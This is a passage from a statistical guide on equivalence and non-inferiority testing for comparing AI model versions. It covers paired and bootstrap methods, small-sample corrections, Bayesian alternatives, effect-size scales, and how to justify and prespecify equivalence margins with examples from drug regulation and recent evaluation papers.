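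Paired analysis requires records that link the two versions' answers to the same prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results on 5,000 items but did not link them across conditions, so it ran TOST on the averages of only three runs. It names McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, as a stronger option. But McNemar's test uses a null hypothesis of no difference, so a paired TOST on the 5,000 items would have been better suited to a claim of equivalence.

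The formula can mislead when a behaviour is rare. If neither version gives a misaligned answer to any of 200 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the versions appear equivalent within any margin. But a version that misbehaves 1.5% of the time would produce no misaligned answers to 200 prompts about one time in 20. Score methods avoid this problem by calculating the standard error as if the true difference were at the margin.

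### Bootstrap intervals

When a trait has no simple formula for its standard error, the evaluator can estimate the interval by resampling. For the warmth scores, the evaluator draws 400 prompts at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean difference. After thousands of repetitions, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results form a 90% interval, which the evaluator compares with ±Δ as before. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which studies changes in the models that grade other models' answers, uses 20,000 repetitions. In one comparison with only 33 observations, its 90% interval extended 0.427 standard deviations from zero. The paper calls the result inconclusive because that interval is too wide for any defensible margin.

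Resampling should draw whole prompts, keeping all the answers to each prompt together. If each version answered every prompt ten times, resampling those answers as if they came from separate prompts would make the interval too narrow. To match TOST, the interval must also leave 5% of the resampled estimates on each side, so the shortest interval containing 90% of them is unsuitable if their distribution is skewed.

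Bootstrap intervals are unreliable when the sample is very small. With ten prompts and roughly bell-shaped differences, a percentile interval is about 15% narrower than the corresponding t interval. That would make an ordinary significance test more likely to find a difference that doesn't exist, and it makes an equivalence test more likely to pass two versions that aren't equivalent. If every score in the sample is zero, every resample will be zero too, so the interval will have no width.

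### Small samples and corrections

In small or noisy samples, TOST can fail to show equivalence even when the two versions are equivalent. The 90% interval extends about 1.65 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the standard error is more than Δ/1.65, the interval is wider than the range from −Δ to +Δ, and the test fails even if the observed difference is exactly zero. With a margin of three points and a standard deviation of 15, this happens with fewer than 70 prompts.

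Just above that size, passing is possible but unlikely, and the risk of a false pass is well below the permitted 5%. Boulaguiem, Quartier and colleagues (2023), in *Finite sample corrections for average equivalence testing*, propose using up the unused part of that risk. Their method, the α-TOST, raises the significance level of the two tests until the chance of passing at a true difference of Δ is exactly 5%. The evaluator then uses a correspondingly narrower interval. For the warmth scores, treating the standard deviation as known to be 15, the effect is as follows:

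| Prompts | Standard error | TOST passes if the true difference is 3 | TOST passes if the true difference is 0 | α-TOST passes if the true difference is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.94 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 80 | 1.68 | 2.3% | 11% | 24% |
| 100 | 1.50 | 4.1% | 28% | 33% |
| 400 | 0.75 | 5.0% | 98% | 98% |

With 60 prompts, the α-TOST runs each test at a significance level of about 9%, which corresponds to an 82% confidence interval. The versions pass if the observed difference is within 0.4 points of zero. With 400 prompts, the α-TOST is practically the same as the TOST.

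In practice the evaluator has to estimate the standard deviation, so the correction is only approximate. Boulaguiem and colleagues simulated 10,000 combinations of sample size and variability. The false pass rate exceeded 5% in fewer than 1% of them, and the highest was 5.3%. They also applied the method to data on how much antifungal drug two products deposited in pig skin. The data were too variable to show equivalence under TOST, but they did show it under the α-TOST. The R package *cTOST* (Boulaguiem, Guerrier and Couturier, 2025) does the calculation.

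Earlier attempts to gain power had worse drawbacks. Anderson and Hauck's test can exceed the 5% limit, and with noisy data it can declare equivalence even when the observed difference is outside the margin. Another test stays within the limit, but its rejection region can have an odd shape that is hard to interpret. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) notes that when the standard deviation is unknown, as it nearly always is, no single test is the most powerful in every case.

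A pass from a corrected test on a small sample is still weak evidence of equivalence. With 60 prompts, two identical versions pass the α-TOST 16% of the time and two versions that differ by three points pass 5% of the time, so a pass is only about three times as likely if the versions are the same. With 400 prompts, it is about 20 times as likely. Drug researchers may be unable to recruit more patients, but evaluators of language models can usually write more prompts, which is a better remedy than correcting the test.

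### The Bayesian counterpart

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution for the true difference before seeing the data, and use the data to update it to a posterior. They replace the equivalence margin with a region of practical equivalence, a name that *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* traces to Kruschke. The usual decision rule uses the 95% highest-density interval, which contains the most probable 95% of values under the posterior. The evaluator accepts equivalence if this interval lies inside the region, rejects it if the interval lies wholly outside, and withholds judgement if the interval overlaps the edge.

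With a flat prior, which favours no value over another, the warmth scores give a 95% interval of about −3.07 to −0.13, the same as the ordinary confidence interval. The interval extends below −3, the lower edge of the region, so the evaluator withholds judgement. Unlike TOST, the posterior also gives the probability that the true difference is within three points of zero, which is about 97%.

The choice of prior can change the result of the test. Suppose the evaluator expects little change and uses a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of two points. The interval then shifts to between −2.78 and −0.03, and the versions count as equivalent. A developer who starts by assuming that an update changed little has assumed part of what the test was supposed to show. *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* addresses the related question of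 how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over the other. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis, but it still depends on the evaluator's prior for the possible differences.

In *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, Lindley (1998) argues that judging equivalence is a decision, so the analysis should include how bad each possible error would be. He finds that the results can differ seriously from those of significance tests. In a simple version with the flat prior, the odds are about 31 to 1 that the difference in warmth is within the margin. Replacing the old version is then worthwhile unless a harmful replacement would be more than 31 times as bad as needlessly keeping the old one. TOST can account for the severity of these errors only through the choice of margin and error rate.

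## Effect-size scales and conventional thresholds

An evaluator can state a margin in the trait's own units, as a ratio of the new value to the old, or in standard deviations. Many papers use standard deviations with a conventional threshold, such as 0.2. Changes that are the same size on one scale can differ in size on another, so the same two versions can pass an equivalence test on one scale and fail on another.

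### Four scales

Two of the scales come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen. Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, defines d as the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation within each population, and h as the difference between two proportions after an arcsine transformation. If p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates, and M₁ and M₂ the old and new mean scores, the scales are:

| Scale | Formula | Changes it treats as equal |
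|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | p₂ − p₁ or M₂ − M₁ | 1% to 3%, and 50% to 52% |
| Ratio | p₂/p₁ or M₂/M₁ | 1% to 3%, and 20% to 60% |
| Cohen's d | (M₂ − M₁)/SD | 3 points when the SD is 15, and 4 points when it is 20 |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √p₂ − 2 arcsin √p₁ | 5% to 10%, and 40% to 50% |

The FDA's limits of 80% and 125% are a margin on the ratio scale. They are equally far from 1 on a logarithmic scale, because 0.8 is 1/1.25. A ratio of scores makes sense only if zero means the trait is absent. On a sycophancy scale from one to seven, a rise from 2 to 4 looks like a doubling, but if the evaluator relabels the scale zero to six, the same rise is from 1 to 3 and looks like a tripling.

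Rates near 0% or 100% vary less from sample to sample than rates near 50%, and the arcsine in h corrects for this. According to the documentation for *h_prop*, a function for the language R, the standard error of h is about √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), whatever the rates. So for given sample sizes, changes with the same h are about equally easy to detect. With 5,000 answers per version, a rise from 50% to 52% has an h of 0.04 and a z of about 2, while a rise from 1% to 3% has an h of 0.15 and a z of about 7.

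Here is how four changes fare against a margin on each scale. With 20,000 answers per version, every 90% interval falls entirely inside or entirely outside the margin:

| Change in rate | Raw difference, margin 3 points | h, margin 0.10 | Ratio, margin 0.8 to 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 54% | 4.0, outside | 0.08, inside | 1.08, inside |
| 50% to 52% | 2.0, inside | 0.04, inside | 1.04, inside |
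| 1% to 3% | 2.0, inside | 0.15, outside | 3.0, outside |
| 0.4% to 0.9% | 0.5, inside | 0.06, inside | 2.25, outside |

### When a rare behaviour calls for a ratio

The last row is Kaplan's example of a rising misalignment rate. The new version gives more than twice as many misaligned answers, but it fails only on the ratio scale. With a starting rate of 0.4%, a margin of three points would allow the rate to rise more than eightfold, and even an h of 0.10 would allow it to triple.

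A ratio is better when the behaviour is rare, each instance does harm, and people have accepted the old rate as tolerable. If usage stays the same, doubling the rate doubles the number of incidents. A ratio is also more likely to carry over from the test to everyday use. Evaluators often pick prompts that provoke the behaviour, so they measure far higher rates than users would see. Suppose the test prompts provoke it 100 times as often as ordinary prompts do, for both versions. A rise from 1% to 3% in the test then corresponds to a rise from 0.01% to 0.03% in use. The difference falls from 2 percentage points to 0.02, but the ratio is still 3.

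Ratios can make a trivial change look alarming, such as a rise from one answer in a million to three in a million. They are undefined if the old version never showed the behaviour, in which case the evaluator needs a small raw margin instead. The evaluator should count the harmful outcome, because the choice of outcome changes the ratio. If compliance with harmful requests rises from 1% to 3%, it triples, but refusals fall from 99% to 97%, a ratio of 0.98.

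Estimating a ratio precisely also takes a lot of data. If x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of harmful answers in two separate samples, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of about √(1/x₁ + 1/x₂) when the behaviour is rare. To rule out a rise by a factor of 1.25, each version must give about 110 harmful answers, even if the two counts turn out identical. At a rate of 0.4%, that takes about 27,000 answers per version, compared with about 3,000 to rule out a doubling.

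*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a related measure for paired answers, the logarithm of (a + 0.5)/(b + 0.5), where a is the number of requests the model answered when given only text but refused in the comparison condition, and b is the number with the reverse change. Six changes in one direction and two in the other give the same value for a set of 100 requests as for a set of 10,000. The measure is therefore useful for studying the direction of change, but an equivalence margin on it would not limit how much the refusal rate changed.

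### Why Cohen's d is unstable for models

Lakens calculates the standard deviation in d with the pooled formula √(((n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²)/(n₁ + n₂ − 2)). Multiplying a margin in d by this standard deviation converts the margin to raw points. In psychology, the standard deviation usually describes how much people differ from one another, but for a model version it describes how much scores differ between prompts and between repeated answers, both of which the evaluator controls.

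Suppose an evaluator scores formality from 0 to 100. Average scores for different prompts have a standard deviation of 12, and repeated answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 16. If the evaluator averages k answers to each prompt, the standard deviation of the resulting scores is √(12² + 16²/k). A new version that is three points more formal then gives these results:

| Answers averaged per prompt | Standard deviation | d for a three-point difference | Raw margin equal to d = 0.2 |
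|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 0.15 | 4.0 points |
| 4 | 14.4 | 0.21 | 2.9 points |
| 16 | 12.6 | 0.24 | 2.5 points |

The new version's formality is the same in every row. But with a margin of 0.2, it counts as equivalent if the evaluator collects one answer per prompt (and uses enough prompts), and as too different if the evaluator collects four.

Changing the prompts has the same effect. Three points is a d of 0.10 when the prompts are more varied (their averages have a standard deviation of 25) and each gets one answer. It is 0.47 when the prompts are very similar (a standard deviation of 5) and each gets 16 answers. A developer who wanted a finding of equivalence could therefore use varied prompts, single answers and an erratic grader, all of which widen the raw margin. Johnston, Thorlund and colleagues (2010) describe a similar problem in health research in *Improving the interpretation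 of quality of life evidence in meta-analyses*. They object that standardised differences depend on how varied the patients are and mean little to decision-makers.

The instability also affects comparisons between models and people. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) calculates d between female and male personality scores from 400 female and 400 male runs. For one model working in Japanese, d for emotionality was 0.54. The standard deviation used here is the spread among runs of one model, whereas in a human study it would be the spread among individuals. If the model's scores had varied half as much from run to run, the same gap would have given a d of 1.08.

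In paired comparisons, an evaluator can instead divide by the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences, which gives d_z. In the earlier warmth example, the margin of three points was 0.15 of the scores' standard deviation but 0.20 of the differences' standard deviation. The two measures agree only when the versions' scores correlate at 0.5. Lakens notes that d_z has no agreed benchmarks. Researchers could reuse the benchmarks for d or lower them to 0.14, 0.35 and 0.57, and neither choice is objectively correct.

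### Where the conventional thresholds came from

The usual benchmarks for both d and h are 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. Cohen proposed them for power analysis (*Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, 1988). Researchers have to assume an effect size to work out how many participants a study needs, and many had no idea what to assume. Cohen intended a medium effect to be one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye. He wanted a small effect to be noticeably smaller than that "but not so small as to be trivial", and a large effect to be as far above medium as small was below it. He acknowledged that he set these values subjectively.

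Conventional thresholds work well for planning. Detecting a small difference between two proportions with 80% power takes 392 people per group, whether the rates are 5% and 10% or 40% and 50%. The thresholds are a much weaker basis for an equivalence margin. Cohen described a difference of 0.2 as not trivial, and his definition doesn't imply that 0.19 is trivial. With a margin of 0.5, an evaluator could declare two versions equivalent even though a careful observer could almost see the difference.

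The labels also vary between papers. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), which compares American and South African physics students, calls any h below 0.2 negligible and any h of 0.5 or more high. *DeflectBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models will produce fallacious arguments, uses "large" only for values of 0.8 and above and leaves those below 0.2 unlabelled. It compares how often models refuse direct requests with how often they refuse the same kind of request in other framings. For GPT-5.5, the political framing gave an h of 1.92, which is as large as a change from 0% to 67%. A difference that large clearly matters, even without a margin to compare it with. But a small h can matter too, since a harmful behaviour could go from never occurring to occurring in almost 1% of answers and still have an h below 0.2.

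The threshold of half a standard deviation comes instead from research on questionnaires about patients' health and well-being. In *Interpretation of Changes in Health-related Quality of Life*, Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich (2003) reviewed 38 studies of the minimally important difference on these questionnaires. Researchers commonly estimate this difference by averaging the change in score among patients who say they are a little better. Norman and colleagues found that most estimates were close to half a standard deviation. Their explanation was that people can distinguish differences of about one part in seven, which is nearly the same size.

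de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, replied that this explanation makes half a standard deviation a threshold for what people can detect. What they consider important is a separate matter, and depends on whom the researchers ask and how they define importance. Farivar, Liu and Hays (2004), in *Half standard deviation estimate of the minimally important difference in HRQOL scores?*, also disputed the figure itself. They recalculated the estimates and got a median of 0.42, with study averages from 0.11 to 2.31. Many of the changes behind them were not minimal, such as patients who had become "much better". In a single trial of 693 people with rheumatoid arthritis, the estimates ran from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on the aspect of health and the criterion for a minimal change.

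So even for patients, half a standard deviation is a rough average over very different cases. The reasoning behind it does not apply to model versions, because the standard deviation in the review came from patients' reports of their own health, while the spread of a model's scores across test prompts does not depend on any user's experience.

### Two studies that cite the conventions

Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, trained a small language model to adjust a loudspeaker's sound in response to requests such as "make it warmer". Eleven listeners compared it with GPT-4o mini on 30 requests, rating from one to five how well each result matched the request. The small model's average rating was 0.115 points higher, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The whole interval is within the margin of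 ±0.25, so the two models count as equivalent. The paper justifies this margin as stricter than ±0.44, which is half the standard deviation of the ratings (0.88).

The comparison with 0.44 is less reassuring than it looks, because that threshold depends on the choice of standard deviation and convention. The standard deviation of 0.88 matches the variation left after the statistical model removes differences between listeners and between requests. Adding those differences back gives about 1.15, and half of that is 0.57. Using 0.2 standard deviations instead of half would reverse the result, since 0.2 of 0.88 is 0.18 and the interval extends beyond it. The margin of 0.25 may be sensible, but it would have to be justified by what a quarter of a point means to a listener.

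*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* tested whether professional translators give lower scores to documents that splice together the work of several translation systems. It set its equivalence margin at ±3 points out of 100, partly because this is close to the conventional threshold of 0.2 standard deviations (individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 to 15 points). Coherent documents scored 1.00 point lower than spliced ones, with a 90% interval from −2.05 to 0.04, which lies within the margin, so the two kinds count as equivalent.

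Individual scores vary far more than system averages, though, and people use the averages to decide which system is better. The nine systems' averages have a standard deviation of 4.09, so three points is about 0.7 standard deviations. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations would be about 0.8 points, and the result would fail the equivalence test. The study does test rankings separately, which partly addresses this concern. It also applied a margin of 0.05 to COMETKIWI, an automatic metric that runs from 0 to 1, although the best and worst systems were only 0.056 apart. Almost any two of the systems would count as equivalent under that margin. The choice did not affect this result, because the interval of −0.006 to 0.007 would have fit inside a much tighter margin.

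### Matching the scale to the trait

Raw points suit common behaviours, such as refusing borderline requests, and ratings whose steps have written descriptions, because the people who rely on the model can judge what a change like five more refusals in every 100 requests would mean. For rare harmful behaviours, a ratio is better, with a raw limit as a fallback when the old model's rate is close to zero. Cohen's h is useful for planning a study, but it makes a poor margin because a change that is easy to detect may not be important.

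Cohen's d is a last resort for scores whose units have no clear meaning, such as the output of a reward model (a model trained to score answers). An evaluator who uses it should calculate the standard deviation of the old version's scores once, using a fixed set of prompts and a fixed number of answers per prompt. Multiplying the chosen d by this standard deviation gives a margin in raw units, which the evaluator can record before running the new version. Later changes to the prompts or the number of answers per prompt then won't change the margin.

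## Justifying an equivalence margin

Choosing a scale fixes the units of a margin but not its size. An evaluator who sets the margin at three points is asserting that a drop of 2.9 points would not matter to the people who rely on the model. A statistical test cannot make that judgement, so the evaluator needs to give a reason for it. Evaluators have based margins on five things: the consequences of a wrong decision, differences that people can judge for themselves, a fraction of a known effect, the noise between runs of one version, and the smallest difference they can detect within their budget.

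Drug regulators have written the most detailed rules on justifying a margin. The European Medicines Agency's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) has a section on margins and would replace the agency's 2005 guideline on choosing them. The consultation ended on 31 May 2026, and the agency's web page still listed the guideline as a draft in August.

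### The cost of a wrong decision

The most direct method is to find the difference at which replacing the old version stops being worthwhile. Suppose a company uses a model to sort 10,000 customer messages a month. A cheaper new version would save $600 a month, and each message sent to the wrong department costs $4 to correct. The saving covers 150 extra mistakes, or 1.5% of messages, so the margin for a rise in the error rate is 1.5 percentage points. If the model issued refunds instead and each wrong one cost $40, the saving would cover only 15 mistakes, and the margin would be 0.15 percentage points.

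An evaluator who can't put a monetary value on errors may be able to value them in working time. Brom and Li (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, study models that choose among options supplied by the caller and attach a probability to each. Software acts on the confident choices and sends the rest to a person. To compare two rules for deciding which cases to send, Brom and Li count the extra human reviews for each wrong action avoided. If a stricter rule sends 60 more cases per thousand to a person and prevents three wrong actions, it requires 20 extra reviews for each wrong action avoided. It is worth adopting only if avoiding one wrong action is worth more than 20 reviews. An evaluator can use the same kind of ratio to set a margin. If a new version saves 40 reviews per thousand cases and avoiding one wrong action is worth 20 reviews, the saving offsets two extra wrong actions per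 thousand, which gives a margin of 0.2 percentage points.

A change in one direction can also matter more than an equal change in the other. Refusing one more borderline request may waste a minute of someone's time, while answering one more may do real harm. Limits of −1 and +3 points on the refusal rate could then make more sense than ±2. The two one-sided tests work the same way with unequal limits, although the European Medicines Agency usually expects symmetric ones.

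The main objection is that someone has to decide how much a failure costs, and that is often the party that gains from the replacement. The company in the example counted its staff's time but not its customers' annoyance. Brom and Li say that statistics can't settle which error is worse, and that the choice has to involve whoever is accountable for the process.

The European Medicines Agency is stricter. When it weighs the results of a finished trial, it may accept a modest loss of efficacy for a proven advantage, such as fewer side effects, but it does not let a sponsor widen the margin in advance for advantages the sponsor expects. By that rule, the $600 saving should play no part in the margin. A company deciding only for itself can reasonably ignore the rule, but a developer that tells customers two versions are equivalent should follow it, because the customers bear the extra errors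 whether or not they share the saving.

### An anchor that people can judge

When nobody can say what a difference is worth, people may still be able to say whether they notice it. An anchor is a question that people can answer from experience, and the evaluator uses their answers to interpret a score that means little on its own. In *Using anchor-based methods to determine the smallest effect size of interest*, Anvari and Lakens (2021) took the method that health researchers use to estimate the minimally important difference and applied it to a mood questionnaire. People filled it in twice and also said whether they felt different.

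Suppose an automatic grader scores a model's summaries of medical notes from 0 to 100. Doctors review batches of summaries from several versions of the model and say whether each batch needed the usual amount of correction, a little more, or much more. Batches that needed the usual amount average one point below the old version's score, and batches that needed a little more average six points below it. Six points is then an estimate of the smallest drop in score that doctors notice.

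The margin should be lower than six points, because six is an average over batches in which doctors had already noticed a loss, and for some of those batches the loss was probably only three or four points. Anchors estimate the minimal clinically important difference, and the European Medicines Agency expects a clinically irrelevant difference to be smaller than that.

The agency also recommends citing earlier trials in which researchers judged a difference of a given size irrelevant, and consulting experts or patient representatives where evidence is scarce. Model evaluators could use past updates in the same way. If an update lowered the summary score by two points and the doctors' workload stayed the same, that is some evidence that a two-point drop is tolerable.

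If the doctors' answers barely correlate with the grader's scores, the average score change in each group is weak evidence for a margin. Doctors also react to particular summaries, while the margin limits the change in an average, and a 40-point drop on one summary in 20 lowers the average by only two points. Finally, people can't report errors they don't notice, such as a wrong dose in a fluent sentence. Anchors work best for traits that users experience directly, so they matter most for changes in a model's character.

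### A fraction of a known effect

When it would be unethical to give patients a placebo, drug companies compare the new drug with an established one and infer that the new drug would also have beaten a placebo. The fixed-margin approach does this in two steps. In an example from the European Medicines Agency, past trials show that the established drug beats placebo by between 10 and 16 points (a 95% interval). The company uses the lower limit, in case the true advantage is that small. A new drug that is less than 10 points worse than the established one would still beat placebo, so 10 is the largest possible margin. Companies normally use only part of it. A margin of 4 preserves at least (10 − 4)/10, or 60%, of the established drug's benefit.

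In the second step, the sponsor compares the two drugs in a new trial and checks that the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above −4. An interval from −3 to +1 would pass.

The inference relies on what the agency calls the constancy assumption, that the established drug works as well now as it did in the earlier trials. Suppose patients or standard care have changed, and the established drug's advantage over placebo is now only three points. A new drug that is 3.5 points worse than the established one is still inside the margin, although it is worse than a placebo. Requiring the new drug to preserve a larger fraction of the established drug's benefit leaves more room for such changes.

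For model versions, a version already judged unacceptable can serve as the placebo. Suppose a developer withdrew a version because it refused 78% of harmful requests, while the current version refuses 92%. With 2,400 answers from each, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 12 to 16 points. The developer allows a new version to lose at most a quarter of the lower limit, which gives a margin of three points. The new version refuses 90.8% of requests, against 92% for the current one, with 5,000 answers from each. The interval for the difference runs from −2.3 to −0.1 points, so the new version passes the non-inferiority test. If both intervals contain the true values, the new version's refusal rate is at least 9.7 points higher than the withdrawn version's.

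Model evaluators have an advantage over drug companies here. The European Medicines Agency considers a three-arm trial (new drug, established drug and placebo) the best design scientifically, but often hard to justify ethically. An evaluator who still has the unacceptable version can run it again with the same prompts and grader and measure the distance directly. An evaluator without access to it has to rely on that version's old scores, and so on the constancy assumption, which a change of grader or system prompt can break.

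The agency warns that a fraction doesn't justify a margin by itself. If a drug cures 80 more patients in every 100 than a placebo, preserving 60% of that benefit would still allow 32 fewer cures. A weak reference version can inflate the margin for a model in the same way. A margin set at a quarter of the distance from a version that refuses only 20% of harmful requests would be 18 points. The reference should therefore be the best version that people have rejected. The evaluator still has to explain what the permitted loss means, which in the example is that compliance with harmful requests could rise from 8% to almost 11%.

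### Noise and budget describe the measurement

Some evaluators base the margin on how much the old version's scores vary. They run it several times and set the margin just above the largest difference between runs. They reason that if users already experience swings of two points, a new version within two points of the old one doesn't expose them to a larger difference. The FDA's old criterion for individual bioequivalence followed similar reasoning.

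The argument has some force for variation between single answers, which users do experience, but it is weak for scores averaged over a whole run. Random swings cancel out over time, but a lasting two-point drop in accuracy produces about 2,000 more wrong answers over 100,000 requests. The noise also shrinks as the evaluator adds prompts, so a margin based on it would shrink too, even though users' needs have not changed.

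This method would have produced a margin of zero in one study. Patodiya (2026), in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, ran 24 files of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder on one laptop. The files differed in size and numerical precision. Each run always used the highest-scoring token, and every repeated run reproduced the earlier output exactly.

Patodiya's energy measurements did vary between runs. Energy per token differed by up to 19.5% between two sessions with the same file, so session effects alone might make two files appear to differ by a factor of 1.43. Patodiya therefore highlighted an energy difference only if it was at least 40% or a repeated comparison supported it. This rule guards against reporting a difference that isn't real, but it doesn't show how large a real difference has to be before it matters.

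Evaluators also commonly base the margin on their budget, counting the available prompts and adopting the smallest margin that the study could realistically meet. Brom and Li openly do this. They set a margin of two points for accuracy because an accuracy near 95% on 2,000 items has a 95% interval of about one point on each side. They describe two points as the smallest margin that a paired comparison can show, and they advise using a smaller one where errors have serious consequences.

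By the same reasoning, an evaluator with 200 items would get a margin of about six points and one with 20,000 items would get 0.6, so collecting less data would make a larger difference acceptable. At this level of accuracy, even a two-point margin allows the error rate to rise from 5% to 7%, a 40% increase in errors. If each of two methods gets 50 items right that the other gets wrong, the 95% interval for the paired difference is about ±1 point, so a margin only slightly above one point, rather than two, would have been attainable.

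The choice of margin affects Brom and Li's findings. They report how many labelled examples the open model Laya needs to be non-inferior to Jev, a model available only through an API. The number ranged from 250 to 8,000 across domains, and in one domain no number they tried was enough. A stricter margin could only raise these numbers.

According to the European Medicines Agency, if a trial of feasible size can't exclude a relevant difference, it is not good practice to define "an arbitrary achievable margin", and the sponsor should admit that the trial can't support the claim. Similarly, an evaluator comparing model versions should justify the margin on other grounds before checking whether a study can meet it given the budget and the noise. If it can't, the evaluator needs more data or has to give up the claim.

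### Four more margins from 2026

*Response drift across frontier large language models* reports how far ten models' answers deviated from expert reference answers, as rated by 47 people. Two models deviated by 47% to 49% and the other eight by 78% to 81%. The paper declares all 28 pairs among the eight equivalent within a margin of ±5 points. It argues that five points is negligible because the gap between the two groups is 30 to 48 points, depending on the subject.

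That shows the tier gap is large, but it doesn't establish that a five-point difference is too small to matter. Knowing that two other models are far better doesn't help someone choose among the eight. Five points of deviation is 0.2 of a step on the five-point rating scale, equivalent to one answer in five dropping a full step, and the paper would need to explain why that doesn't matter. The paper calls the margin pre-specified, yet the gap that justifies it comes from the same data. For professional knowledge, the gap is only 19.2 points, so five points is about a quarter of it.

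The verdict for the most distant pairs is also doubtful. Llama and DeepSeek differ by 2.9 points. The paper's confidence intervals imply that, under the unpaired test it describes, the 90% interval for this difference reaches about 6.6 points, which is outside the margin. A paired test could have been precise enough for this pair to pass.

Patodiya tests whether lowering a model's precision reduces the number of programming tasks it solves, with a margin of three points, or about 16 of 542 tasks. The margin was chosen to be smaller than the gain from moving from the 3-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion one, which is at least 5.2 points at the precisions where both models work properly. This is a better comparison than a gap between tiers because readers actually face the choice between the two models. The larger model uses about twice as much energy per solved task, so people who choose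 it anyway evidently value a gain of about five points. But they might also value a gain of three points, which is more than half of 5.2.

Patodiya acknowledges choosing the margin after seeing the data, and reports that the main verdicts hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. That range is narrow, but the disclosure lets readers apply their own margins. In one comparison, for example, the 90% interval extends to the smaller model being 2.4 points worse than a heavily compressed larger one. For a reader who can tolerate a loss of only two points, this result does not show that the smaller model is non-inferior.

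*NOLLI* compares models' accuracy on the same kinds of puzzle in English and Korean. Its designers adjusted the puzzles until a reference model scored within 10 points of 75% on the easy level, 50% on the medium and 25% on the hard. They set the equivalence margin in advance at ±10 points to match that tolerance. This supports the modest claim that translation changes difficulty by less than the benchmark's own tolerance.

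Ten points either way, the width of the bands, would be a poor margin for comparing model versions. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on the English puzzles and Gemini 3.1 scored 75.8%, and with 2,400 puzzles each they would count as equivalent. The width of the bands may also partly reflect measurement error. The designers checked each level with 100 puzzles, which gives a standard error of five points at 50% accuracy, so a band extends two standard errors either way.

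An equivalence margin can be based on the effect that a rival theory predicts. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that models fail at long chains of exact steps because of their architecture, not because they prefer short reasoning. In one test, encouraging models to reason for longer raised accuracy by about one percentage point, which the paper found equivalent to no change within a margin of ±5 percentage points. Five points is also the smallest gain from fine-tuning that the rival explanation predicts, according to the paper.

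A margin like this can be a good one, because ruling out every effect that a theory predicts counts against the theory. But the theory itself has to make the prediction, and here the paper derived the figure from its own experiment, in which models gained an average of 5.7 points when they were told the right number of steps. Some models gained as little as 3.6 points, and an effect of that size would fall inside the margin.

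The data are a bigger problem than the margin, because the test uses the averages of only three runs. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns against counting observations as independent when they share the same experimental conditions. The three runs were all at temperature zero and differed only through small irregularities in the computing, so they provide little evidence of how the result would vary with other puzzles. The standard error therefore omits the main source of variation, and even a well-justified margin can't make up for that. The paper that reports the test calls its claim of equivalence suggestive.

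### What fixing the margin in advance can do

An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the result can nearly always find one that the versions meet. Suppose users can tolerate a difference of less than three points, the true difference is exactly three, and the standard error is 0.75, as in the earlier warmth example. With a margin of three points, the versions pass 5% of the time. If the evaluator widens the margin to four points whenever the versions fail, the pass rate rises to 38%, and widening it to five points raises it to 85%. The evaluator would still report that the versions are equivalent, and few readers would realise that the risk of a wrong verdict was no longer 5%.

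Writing the margin down beforehand prevents it from being chosen to fit the results. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, because a sponsor can hardly prove that the data did not influence the choice. The traits and prompts also have to be fixed in advance. Krishnamachari advises researchers to choose one primary measure and list the test conditions before running any tests, and then to report every condition, including the unfavourable ones. For a version comparison, the record should include the margin with its units and reason, the trait, the prompts, the configuration, the error rate and a date that outsiders can check.

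Prespecifying a margin doesn't justify its size. An evaluator who registers a margin of 20 points a year ahead has shown only that the new results didn't influence it. Patodiya didn't fix the margin in advance, as *NOLLI* did, but gave a reason for it that is more useful to someone choosing between models. Earlier results can also influence a prespecified margin. A developer who has seen refusal rates move by about two points with each update can register a margin of four points and be fairly sure of passing.

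The European Medicines Agency notes that a predefined margin may no longer be appropriate if the established drug performs differently than the sponsor assumed. Suppose an evaluator comparing two model versions expects the old one to misbehave in 5% of answers and sets a margin of one percentage point. If the actual rate is 0.5%, the same margin lets the new version misbehave almost three times as often. The evaluator can avoid this by registering a rule for calculating the margin, such as a fifth of the old version's measured rate. The analysis then has to allow for the uncertainty in that measured rate.

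### Questions to ask of a stated margin

- How many extra failures would the margin allow in 10,000 uses, and who would bear them?
- Who decided that a difference of this size doesn't matter, and do they gain if the versions pass?
- Would the margin change if the evaluator had ten times as many prompts? If so, it describes the measurement.
- Does the reason explain why a difference this size is unimportant, or only that some other difference is bigger?
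- If the margin is a fraction of a distance, why that fraction, and why that reference version?
- Is there a dated record of the margin from before the new version ran, and does the stated reason depend on results from the same study?
- Which versions or models that people already regard as different would count as equivalent under this margin?
- At what margin would the verdict change, and would it survive the one that suits the reader's own use?

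## Margins for a change of character

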